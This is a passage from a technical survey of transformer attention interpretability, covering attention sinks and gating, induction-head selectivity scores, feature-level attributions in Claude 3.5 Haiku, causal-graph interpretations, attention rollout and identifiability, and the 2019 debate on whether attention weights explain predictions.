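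Fu and colleagues found that idle heads persist even without the sink. They scored each head by its average gate, using $1 - A_{i1}$ in ordinary models, the share of attention outside the sink in models with a learned sink, and the explicit gate in gated models. In all three designs, a few heads in each layer had high scores and many had low ones. They call this imbalance head collapse, a term Cheng and colleagues use for heads that have the same map. The imbalance grew during training, fastest in gated models, which have a working gate from the start.

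Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss that penalises differences between the average gates of the heads in a layer. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Four heads with average gates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a coefficient of 1.15, and four heads with equal gates have a coefficient of 0. But the term doesn't measure whether the heads are useful. The coefficient is also 0 for four heads with average gates of 0.1, and for four equally active heads that all attend to the same parent.

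Fu and colleagues trained models of three sizes and averaged their accuracy over ten tests:

| Parameters | Ordinary | Ordinary, balanced | Learned sink | Learned sink, balanced | Gated | Gated, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| 1 billion | 42.6 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| 2 billion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 47.7 |

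The balancing term helped in every case, by 0.15 to 1.4 points. Fu and colleagues conclude that gated attention performs best, but without the balancing term, the learned sink performed slightly better at the two larger sizes.

In existing models, the most active heads changed little, and the term made the others more active to match them. Fu and colleagues therefore exempted the most active heads and balanced only the rest. Llama-3.1-8B then averaged 59.0% on six reasoning tests, compared with 56.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its score on one reading test fell from 46.3 to 41.8.

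### Where sinks persist

First-token sinks remain common in models with ordinary softmax attention, including the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink, but Fu and colleagues report that its first token can still receive substantial weight. In such a model, the true gate is the weight that remains after subtracting the shares of both the learned sink and the first token. Other tokens could absorb weight too, so Fu and colleagues suggest searching for any token with a high weight and a short value vector.

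Removing one kind of sink can make another more common. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to vision transformers, the no-operation sinks disappeared but broadcast sinks increased. Adding a separate path for sharing information across the image then reduced the broadcast sinks. Registers, extra tokens meant to absorb stray attention, took most of the sink weight from other tokens, but some became no-operation sinks and others broadcast sinks.

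The effect of gating may also depend on scale. In the million-parameter models of Rizwan and colleagues, gating did not produce the large reduction in the sink that Qiu and colleagues had reported, so it is worth checking whether the sink has gone after adding a gate to a small synthetic model.

Rizwan and colleagues note that published measurements of gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens, while Kimi K3, which combines gating with other changes, accepts a million. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 replaces softmax attention with a fixed-size running summary. Those layers have no softmax weights to save, so a reader can look for first-token sinks only in the other 24.

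## Reading heads in pretrained language models

Unlike the synthetic sequences, ordinary text comes with no list of each token's parents. In "Ann dropped the glass because she slipped", the word "she" refers to Ann, but it is also the subject of "slipped", and "because" makes a word like it likely to come next. Several graphs would fit this sentence, and none of them describes the process that produced it, so parent share can't be calculated. Researchers instead describe a pattern in advance and measure how closely each head follows it.

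### Tests for a stated pattern

The table shows five common patterns and their targets for the last token of an invented sequence: blue, fork, seven, moss, fork.

| Pattern | What the head attends to | Target here |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the token just before the current one | moss |
| Induction | the token after an earlier copy of the current one | seven |
| Duplicate token | an earlier copy of the current token | the first "fork" |
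| First token | position 1 | blue |
| Self | the current token | the last "fork" |

In natural text, a single large attention weight can fit more than one pattern. In "no no", for example, a large weight from the second word to the first fits both a head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to duplicates. A head may also attend to a word because of its meaning, regardless of its position. Random sequences with a planted repetition largely avoid these problems, because the repetition is the only regularity and the researcher knows where the target is.

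In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B and ending with a second A, as in the checkpoint study described earlier. Xu tested for the five patterns above and for a local pattern, measured as the average attention weight on the tokens two to five places back.

### The selectivity score

Xu defines a head's selectivity for a pattern as

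$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ the number of targets. With 256 tokens and one target, the baseline is 1/255, or 0.0039. A head that gives B a weight of 0.2 has a selectivity of 51.

A head needs a selectivity of at least 30 to be labeled with a pattern, 50 to count as part of the induction circuit, and 100 to count as part of the previous-token circuit. At this length, those thresholds correspond to attention weights of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.39 on the target.

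The formula can't give a value above 255 here, yet Xu reports induction scores of up to 681 and a previous-token score of nearly 100 million. The reported scores must therefore use a measured baseline, the weight that the head actually gives to other positions. Xu's figures for one small model fit this reading. A head there gave 0.268 of its weight to the target and 0.003 to an average other position, for a reported selectivity of 95. (The rounded figures give 89.)

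With a measured baseline, the selectivity score has no upper limit, and a sink head can score well while putting almost no weight on the target. Suppose a head puts 0.985 on the first token and 0.01 on the target, and divides the remaining 0.005 among the other 254 tokens. If the baseline leaves out the first token, the head's selectivity is 508, ten times the threshold for an induction head. It is therefore best to report the weight on the target along with the selectivity.

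The threshold of 50 comes from one model, Pythia 410M. Removing all 11 heads above it reduced that model's accuracy on the random sequences to zero. In Pythia 1B, three heads pass the threshold, but three more with scores between 30 and 50 also contribute. Xu estimated a noise floor by scoring attention to randomly chosen positions. A score of 2 was above the 99th percentile of those scores in all five models tested, so a head can have a real preference for a pattern and still score far below the threshold.

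### What the screen found

The small model in the example above has 51 million parameters. Xu trained it on simple stories, some of which include a code word that the model must later recall. Before testing for patterns, Xu ranked the heads by how many independent directions their outputs span across different sequences. A head that always produces multiples of the same vector scores 1. The scores of four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to about 22 as the model learned the task.

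Those four heads gave the code word between 0.14 and 0.27 of their attention. Removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer left it at 85%. But in five more training runs with different random seeds, the ranking picked out different heads, all in the last three of the eight layers. A head's label in one trained model therefore doesn't carry over to another with the same design.

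In larger models, sinks complicate the labels. First-token attention was the best-fitting pattern for 54% to 78% of the heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE. One head in Pythia 410M had a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, and removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the random sequences. If each head got only its best-fitting label, this one would count as a sink and nothing else. Xu therefore screened every head for induction separately, then removed the heads that passed:

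| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

These models rarely solved the task, so the results show only that a weak ability depends on a few heads. In OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of the accuracy. Ordinary web text provides stronger evidence for that model. Where the next token had appeared earlier in the text, removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

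Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads have an identifiable specialised function in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The procedure largely predetermines that figure, because it classifies only the top-ranked 30 of 144 heads, or 80 of 384, so the share can't exceed 21%. A separate count based on the noise floor gave about 18% in two of those models, but between 5% and 27% in three larger models.

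### From a map to the features behind it

A pattern test can find only patterns that someone has thought of. HeadVis, the tool from Anthropic that plots heads by several measures, helps researchers look for others. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe how they used it on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Choose a head with an extreme value on some measure, such as the induction score.
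2. Browse its maps on texts where it attends strongly, and guess what connects the tokens.
3. For one pair of tokens, list the features that produced the attention and the features that the head passes on.

A feature here is a direction in the model's internal vectors that tends to be active when something recognisable is present, such as a rhyme sound or the name of a country. Researchers find features by training a separate network to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

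One head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't occurred before, so literal induction can't explain this. In the strongest pair of features, the one active at "gleam" represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the one active at the attended token represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The induction score doesn't track this kind of matching because it counts only literal copying.

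Heads that retrieve information without a literal match can matter a great deal. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks heads by their contribution to the model's output. Removing the 50 top-ranked heads from Qwen3-8B reduced a score for overlap with the correct text from 0.401 to 0. When the heads were chosen by the best competing method, the score fell only to 0.292.

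Labels also fail when one head does several things. Earlier research on how Claude keeps track of line length had identified a head that attends from one line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head's attention maps on a wider range of text, they found two unrelated behaviours. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The head also attends between parts of long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

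To check whether the head's behaviours were separate, the researchers projected its queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions in which they vary most. All three formed a distinct cluster for each behaviour. A previous-token test would detect the behaviours on years and split words but miss the one on line breaks, so the head's label would depend on the test text.

When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. So even the description "attends within years from 1000 to 1999" was wrong, although it fitted the attention maps and the features.

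Another head had seemed to choose the right option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud. In each example the researchers examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant. They suspect this is one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

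The tokens a head attends to can be misleading, because earlier heads may have copied other information to those positions. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends to places. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In ordinary text, however, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

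A behaviour may also be spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement attention layer that could use a mixture of heads to move each feature. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They call these results preliminary. Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model where several heads jointly produce a behaviour that none shows alone.

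### Why a head attends to a token

The third step of the HeadVis workflow relies on query-key attributions, a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced to explain attention scores. Suppose that the vector at the attending position is a sum of features $f_a$, and the vector at the attended position a sum of features $g_b$. The score is then a sum over pairs:

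$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K g_b).$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the head's queries and keys. In practice, there are also terms for constants and for whatever the features fail to capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contributed most.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". An attention map would show an ordinary induction pattern, but the attributions showed that the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, they removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

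The heads that had earlier copied "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" looked like previous-token heads, but their attention scores came mainly from the interaction between a first-name feature and a feature for titles that precede names. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, so position may matter too, but these heads don't simply attend to the previous token regardless of the words.

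Explaining an attention score only partly explains the corresponding weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at other positions too. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for those other positions, but they have to find the ones that matter by hand.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, take a counterfactual approach. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, their poster on the work, defines the goal as finding the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions they write to, without which the head wouldn't have attended to the token. To include the competition between positions, they use relative attention, a token's score minus the average score of the others:

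$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{\ell \le i,\ \ell \ne j} s_{i\ell}.$$

This is a plain sum, so it is easy to divide among the components that contributed to it. A token that gets more than an equal share of the weight always has positive relative attention, but a token with positive relative attention can still get less than an equal share. With scores of 2, 4, −4 and −4, the first token has a relative attention of 3.33 but gets only 12% of the weight, when an equal share is 25%.

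A later version of the method, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), uses the actual attention weight. Its candidate signals are all the combinations of an earlier component and a direction that the head reads. It ranks them by their estimated effect on the weight, then removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It repeats this for each component it finds, which traces a circuit back through the model.

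They tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2, the new method reduced the average circuit from 688 components to 87. Another language model then wrote short descriptions of the signals. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if its description fit texts where the signal was strong more often than it fit random texts. By this modest criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2.

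The circuits also varied with the prompt, changing with the order of the names in GPT-2 and with small differences in wording in Pythia. The same heads received different signals in different groups of prompts, so an explanation of why a head attends to a token may be correct for only one kind of sentence.

### Causal graphs from pretrained attention

Some researchers have tried to recover a graph over the tokens of ordinary text from attention itself. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, begin with a linear causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise:

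$$X = GX + U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = (I-G)^{-1}U.$$

$G_{ij}$ is the direct influence of variable $j$ on variable $i$. The corresponding entry of $(I-G)^{-1}$ is the total influence along all paths. Rohekar and colleagues treat the attention map $A$ in a head's output $AV$ as the total influences, apart from a scaling factor, and the values $V$ as the noise.

Suppose token 1 influences token 2 with strength 0.5, and token 2 influences token 3 with the same strength. The total influences on token 3 are 0.25 from token 1, 0.5 from token 2 and 1 from its own noise. Scaled to sum to 1, they give an attention row of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. On this interpretation, the weight on token 1, a grandparent of token 3, is correct, although it would count as an error under parent share.

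The method finds the direct links by calculating correlations between tokens from $AA^\top$ in the last attention layer, then testing whether each pair remains correlated after controlling for other tokens. It produces a set of graphs that are equally consistent with the test results, so the direction of some arrows may be undetermined. The graphs can include hidden common causes.

The theorem behind the method guarantees that this set contains the true graph only under strong assumptions:

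- A causal model of its own generated each training sequence.
- Each variable is independent of everything except its effects once its parents are known, and no further independences arise by coincidence.
- The values are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- The output vector at each position uniquely identifies the token there.

There is no way to check the first assumption on natural text, so Rohekar and colleagues judged the graphs by their usefulness. For film reviews that the language model BERT had classified as positive or negative, they looked for a small set of words that would change the classification if masked. In reviews of 60 tokens, searches guided by the causal graph found sets of 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 13.1 for searches guided by raw attention. This doesn't show that the arrows between the words are correct, because masking only tests whether the words affect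 the classification.

An attention map can show every parent correctly and still give the wrong graph when treated as a table of total influences. In the ideal first-layer map for the six-token graph, row 2 puts all its weight on token 1, and row 4 puts all its weight on token 2. Because the two rows put weight on different tokens, $AA^\top$ gives a correlation of zero between token 4 and its true parent, token 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the last layer of models that meet its assumptions.

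Attention sinks are another problem for this method. If most rows put nearly all their weight on the first token, the method will tend to make that token a common cause of the other tokens. *C$^2$DLM* (2025) accepts the link between attention and causal graphs but notes that sinks make attention harder to interpret.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to models with a causal mask in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. The mask fixes the order of the tokens, which determines part of the graph in advance. They divide each row of the attention map by its diagonal entry to undo the softmax scaling. This division would be impossible for the ideal first-layer map because most of its diagonal entries are zero. For each sequence, they derive a separate graph from each head in the last layer.

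Researchers took models trained on real games of Othello and chess and gave them sequences of random legal moves. A model was more likely to continue with a legal move when the tests on its attention gave a clear causal structure. In one Othello game, the causal graph derived from attention correctly linked a move to two earlier ones that had made it possible. The relationship between clear structure and legal moves is a correlation, and some sequences may be easier for the model, which could produce both clearer attention and more legal moves.

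"Causal" here describes dependencies among the tokens of one sequence, inferred from observation under the assumptions above. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation supports only the lowest level of causal reasoning, which covers associations but not the effects of interventions. *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths* (2024) uses "causal" for relations described in the text, and measured GPT-2's attention between the cause and the effect in sentences containing words such as "because".

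In models of tabular data, attention can be compared with known causal strengths. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li et al.) examined a pretrained model that predicts one column of a table from the others. In two of its later layers, attention from the predicted column separated direct parents from other columns almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 0.99. This attention reflected the strength of each direct influence but not its sign.

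Total influence, in contrast, was negatively correlated with attention in every layer, because the columns with the largest total influence tended to be distant ancestors that received little attention. Rohekar and colleagues assume the opposite for language models, but the two kinds of model differ too much for this result to refute them. Li and colleagues also found that the six heads of a layer together identified links that no single head identified reliably, so testing one head at a time would have missed them.

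## What attention weights leave out

An attention map can mislead readers about what a model relies on, even when it is drawn and scored correctly. It omits the value vectors that the weights multiply, and other parts of the model carry information that no attention map shows.

### The length of the value vectors

Suppose a head gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 and token 2 a weight of 0.2. If token 1's value vector has length 0.1 and token 2's has length 2, token 1 contributes a vector of length 0.08 to the output. Token 2 contributes one of length 0.4, which is five times as long even though token 2 has a quarter of the weight.

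*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) corrects for this by replacing each weight with the length of the vector that it produces:

$$N_{ij} = \| A_{ij}\, f(x_j) \| = A_{ij}\, \| f(x_j) \|.$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector multiplied by the output matrix. Dividing each row by its sum gives a norm-weighted map, in which the two tokens get 0.17 and 0.83. The correction matters most for attention sinks with value vectors close to zero, because it dims their bright columns.

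Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors may change nothing on a synthetic graph. In the disentangled transformer of Nichani and colleagues, every token starts with a single 1 for its symbol and a single 1 for its position, and the first layer passes these numbers on unchanged. That layer's value vectors therefore all have the same length, so the norm-weighted map equals the ordinary one, which isn't guaranteed in a standard transformer.

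A norm-weighted map still ignores direction, so two tokens can both get large entries even though their contributions cancel. A long vector also has no effect if no later layer uses its direction.

Heads with similar attention maps can have different outputs. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues found this in a 12-layer version of BERT (*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, 2025). In the last layer, nearly all heads had maps with bright columns at full stops and commas. They then took the dot product of every pair of output vectors within each head, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The resulting tables differed between heads. One head linked copies of the same word across the whole text, such as "airport" at positions 1 and 109, while the others favoured tokens closer together.

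If all the rows of a head's map were identical, every position would receive the same output. The links must therefore come from differences between rows that are hard to see beside the bright columns.

### Positions that already hold several tokens

After the first layer, each position may already hold information from several tokens. In an earlier example, the position of the word "a" held information about Zambia.

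*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace such mixtures back to the input. In the form that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies to an image model, the method averages the heads of each layer into one map $\bar A^{(\ell)}$. It then mixes that map equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

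$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}.$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token $j$ has reached position $i$. For a model with two layers and one head in each, the product is an equal mixture of four paths:

$$R = \tfrac14 \left( I + A^{(1)} + A^{(2)} + A^{(2)}A^{(1)} \right).$$

The six-token sequence A, B, B, C, A, B from earlier shows what this mixture can hide. In the ideal solution, tokens 4 and 5 attend to their parents, tokens 2 and 3, in the first layer, and token 6 attends to tokens 4 and 5 in the second.

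| Path to token 6 | Where it starts | Symbols it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream only | token 6 | B |
| Layer 1 only | all six tokens equally | A 1/3, B 1/2, C 1/6 |
| Layer 2 only | tokens 4 and 5 | A 1/2, C 1/2 |
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | tokens 2 and 3 | B |

The model predicts A or C with equal probability, so its output matrix uses only the third path. Rollout nevertheless gives tokens 2, 3, 4 and 5 a share of 0.17 each and token 6 the largest share, 0.29.

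Tokens 2 and 3 do affect the prediction. If token 2 were an A, token 4 would no longer match and the model would predict only A. But these tokens act by changing the second layer's attention weights, and rollout treats all attention weights as fixed. Rollout therefore cannot distinguish the tokens the model copies from the tokens it uses to find them.

Rollout also assumes that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly according to the attention weights (*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, 2023). This leaves out the value vectors, the output matrices and the position-wise networks between attention layers. By convention, rollout weights attention and the residual stream equally, so attention counts for half even in a layer whose heads are all dormant.

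Attention sinks make these problems worse in language models. Suppose every later token places 60% of its attention weight on the first token in each of 12 layers. Rollout moves 30% of the remaining share to the first token at each layer, and the mask prevents any of it from moving back. After 12 layers, the first token has $1 - 0.7^{12}$, or 98.6%, of the total share, even if its value vectors are all zero.

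Rollout was originally meant for models that classify a whole input. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, adapted it to models that generate text. On a question-answering test, rollout found the relevant words with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the rival method. On images, rollout assigned much of its total score to the last two patches of each picture, possibly because of the causal mask. Rollout also gives the same result regardless of which output is being explained.

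A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from a token to a later position. A path with weights of 0.9 and 0.2 counts as 0.18 in rollout but can carry 0.2 in attention flow. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by about four for rollout and about 16 for attention flow, so attention flow is impractical for large models.

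Rollout is safest when used to describe the attention maps themselves. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it this way and specifies that words such as "influence" refer to the rollout calculation, not to what happens to the model's hidden vectors.

### Different weights with the same output

A head whose three visible tokens have the scalar values 0, 1 and 2 outputs 1 whether its weights are (0, 1, 0), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or (0.5, 0, 0.5). The first set puts no weight on tokens 1 and 3, and the last puts none on token 2.

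In general, a head multiplies a row of weights $a$ by the table of value vectors $V$. Adding a row of changes $\tilde a$ leaves the output the same whenever $\tilde a V = 0$. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) calls the weights identifiable if no other weights give the same output. With $n$ tokens, the number of independent changes that have no effect is

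$$n - \operatorname{rank}(V).$$

The rank can't exceed the number of entries in a value vector. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) showed that the weights are therefore undetermined when the sequence is longer than this number. The new weights must also sum to 1, which removes at most one of the available changes. They must stay positive too, but small changes are still possible because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

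The version of BERT that Halevi and colleagues studied has value vectors with 64 entries, and their texts had 128 tokens. Each row of an attention map could therefore change in at least 63 independent ways without affecting the head's output.

In a model with a causal mask, the condition applies to each row separately. Row 10 covers only ten tokens, so its weights may be identifiable even if those in row 100 are not. In the first layer of the disentangled transformer, the weights in every row are identifiable because each value vector contains a 1 in a different position slot.

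If a head passed on only symbols, its output would not always show which token it attended to. In the six-token sequence, tokens 2 and 3 are both B, so token 4 would receive the same symbol from either, although only token 2 is its parent. In sequences where tokens 2 and 3 differ, a head that attended to token 3 would deliver the wrong symbol.

The best reply to the identifiability result is that it concerns one input at a time, while a head has to use the same query and key matrices for every input. The 2021 paper's definition includes a related condition, counting alternative weights only if the head could have produced them. A query has a limited number of dimensions, so a head can't produce every possible row of attention weights over a long sequence.

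Even given this result, a recorded map correctly shows the weights the model used, but a difference between two maps may have no effect.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* proposes removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and calls the remainder effective attention. For the head with values 0, 1 and 2, all three rows of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers sum to 0.6, so they are no longer shares of a whole. Token 3 gets twice as much as token 2, even for the row that puts all its weight on token 2. Effective attention therefore describes the output better than it describes where the head put its weight.

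In BERT, most of the attention to the separator token belonged to the part with no effect. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers another correction, which keeps the weights identifiable and makes each row a probability distribution again.

### Routes through the rest of the model

The four paths in the table above also appear in the simplified transformer that Gibson and colleagues used to study how induction heads form. Their model learns a share for each path:

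$$\hat\pi = w_A x_N + w_B \sum_i A^{(1)}_{Ni} x_i + w_C \sum_i A^{(2)}_{Ni} x_i + w_D \sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} A^{(2)}_{Ni} A^{(1)}_{ij} x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the symbol of token $i$, $N$ is the last position, and the four shares sum to 1. The same two maps from the six-token example predict A or C when $w_C = 1$, and B when $w_D = 1$.

The attention maps don't contain these shares. During the plateau before an induction head forms, $w_A$ is close to 0 and the other three are each about 1/3. A finished induction head has $w_C = 1$. Rollout's equal shares of 1/4 match neither stage.

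Position-wise networks add more routes. In a full two-layer transformer with one head per layer, Gibson and colleagues counted 23 connections between components, including those that supply queries and keys. Early in training, their model spread its first-layer attention almost evenly, and the first position-wise network turned the resulting average directly into a prediction. The second attention layer contributed almost nothing, although it still produced an attention map.

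### Several circuits behind one map

Gibson and colleagues used two attention measures to detect an induction head. One is the average weight from each token to the previous token in the first layer. The other is the total weight, in the second layer, from a token to positions that follow earlier copies of that token. Both were high in models that could estimate new transition tables.

Those maps suggest the ordinary two-layer induction head described earlier. To check this, the researchers recorded the vectors on every connection for 512 sequences. They replaced the vectors on one connection at a time with their average over the sequences and measured the change in the predictions. The most important connections were not the expected ones:

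| What the second attention layer needs | Expected source | Source found by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Query, for the current symbol | the token's own vector | first position-wise network |
| Key, for the preceding symbol | first attention layer | first position-wise network |
| Content to pass on | the attended token's own vector | first position-wise network |

The second position-wise network then turned the result into a prediction. Gibson and colleagues consider the two circuits functionally equivalent, and both would produce the same attention maps. The maps correctly show that the model matches symbols and reads what followed them, but they don't show which components perform these computations.

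Replacing one connection at a time can miss a route that has a backup. The researchers therefore also made small adjustments to the proposed circuit and then replaced all the connections outside it at once. The predictions stayed reasonably close to the originals. They traced this circuit in a single representative model, so other training runs may use the direct route.

A flat attention map can be just as ambiguous. In models that memorised the training tables, the second layer spread its attention widely, but its output was essential. When Gibson and colleagues replaced that output with the one from a sequence with a different table, the model predicted from that table instead.

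The position-wise networks make this possible. The first network gives every pair of neighbouring symbols its own code, so averaging the codes over the sequence retains information about transitions. If each position stored the current and previous symbols separately, the average would show only how often each symbol occurs. The second network uses the averaged codes and the current symbol to make a prediction.

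This circuit can do more than memorise. When the researchers forced the second layer to attend uniformly, models with vectors of about 100 numbers could still learn to estimate new tables. A vector of that size has room for all the transition probabilities between 10 symbols. A previous-token map followed by a flat one can therefore belong to a model that looks up known tables or to one that estimates new ones.

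### The dispute of 2019

Researchers first debated many of these problems using small text classifiers that are now mostly of historical interest. Most were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. This layer took a weighted average of the words' hidden vectors and passed it to a classifier.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. The paper tests recurrent models on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

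To measure agreement, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings from gradients and from leaving out one word at a time. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average tau between attention and gradients was 0.37 for the recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging. The recurrent network's agreement was probably lower because its hidden vector for one word may contain information about all the others.

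They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the output, and a search usually found very different weights that gave almost the same output. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. Detecting diabetes from hospital records was an exception. Changing the weights for patients with diabetes changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

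Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients are not the ground truth and that unimportant words may have lowered the correlations. They also acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the altered weights and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, which checked only whether the weights rank the attention layer's own inputs correctly. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, with recurrent, convolutional or no processing before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again.

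Serrano and Smith found that removing the input with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. Yet in one group of recurrent models, neither removal changed the chosen class for 84% to 90% of the texts. They then removed inputs in order of importance until the class changed. In 10 of the 16 models that processed the text before attention, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, but acknowledged that none of their rankings was sure to find the smallest set of inputs whose removal would change the class.

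In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and had chosen new weights separately for each text, with no guarantee that a single trained model could reproduce them all. A two-class model also reduces an average film review of 179 tokens to one number. By the counting argument above, 177 independent changes to the weights would leave that number the same, so it is not surprising to find alternative weights that give the same output.

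"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, replacing the learned weights with uniform ones lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by less than 0.01. Those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains a model's predictions, because if a model doesn't need attention, its predictions will hardly change when the weights do. The paper also compared eight models trained from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a great deal between runs, so large differences from altered weights were less surprising there.

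Next, they trained complete models to keep the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those of Jain and Wallace. Finally, they imposed various weights on a simple network that sees each word without its context. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Imposed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
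|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful to a different network, while the alternatives did much worse on three of the four datasets. The weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but this doesn't prove that the original model relied on those words in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing.

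Kadem and Zheng credit this exchange with separating whether an explanation makes sense to people (plausibility) from whether it correctly describes how the model reached its output (faithfulness). In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg set out tests for faithfulness. Removing the parts that an explanation marks as important should do substantial damage, removing the others should not, and equivalent models should get the same explanation. Kadem and Zheng note that these tests assume that components are independent, which duplicate heads are not.

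### Evidence from language models since 2025

The 2019 classifiers had one or two attention layers, while language models have dozens or more heads spread over many layers. Recent results don't fully support either side. Xu's removal of induction heads, described earlier, showed that attention patterns can be a good guide to which heads matter for a task.

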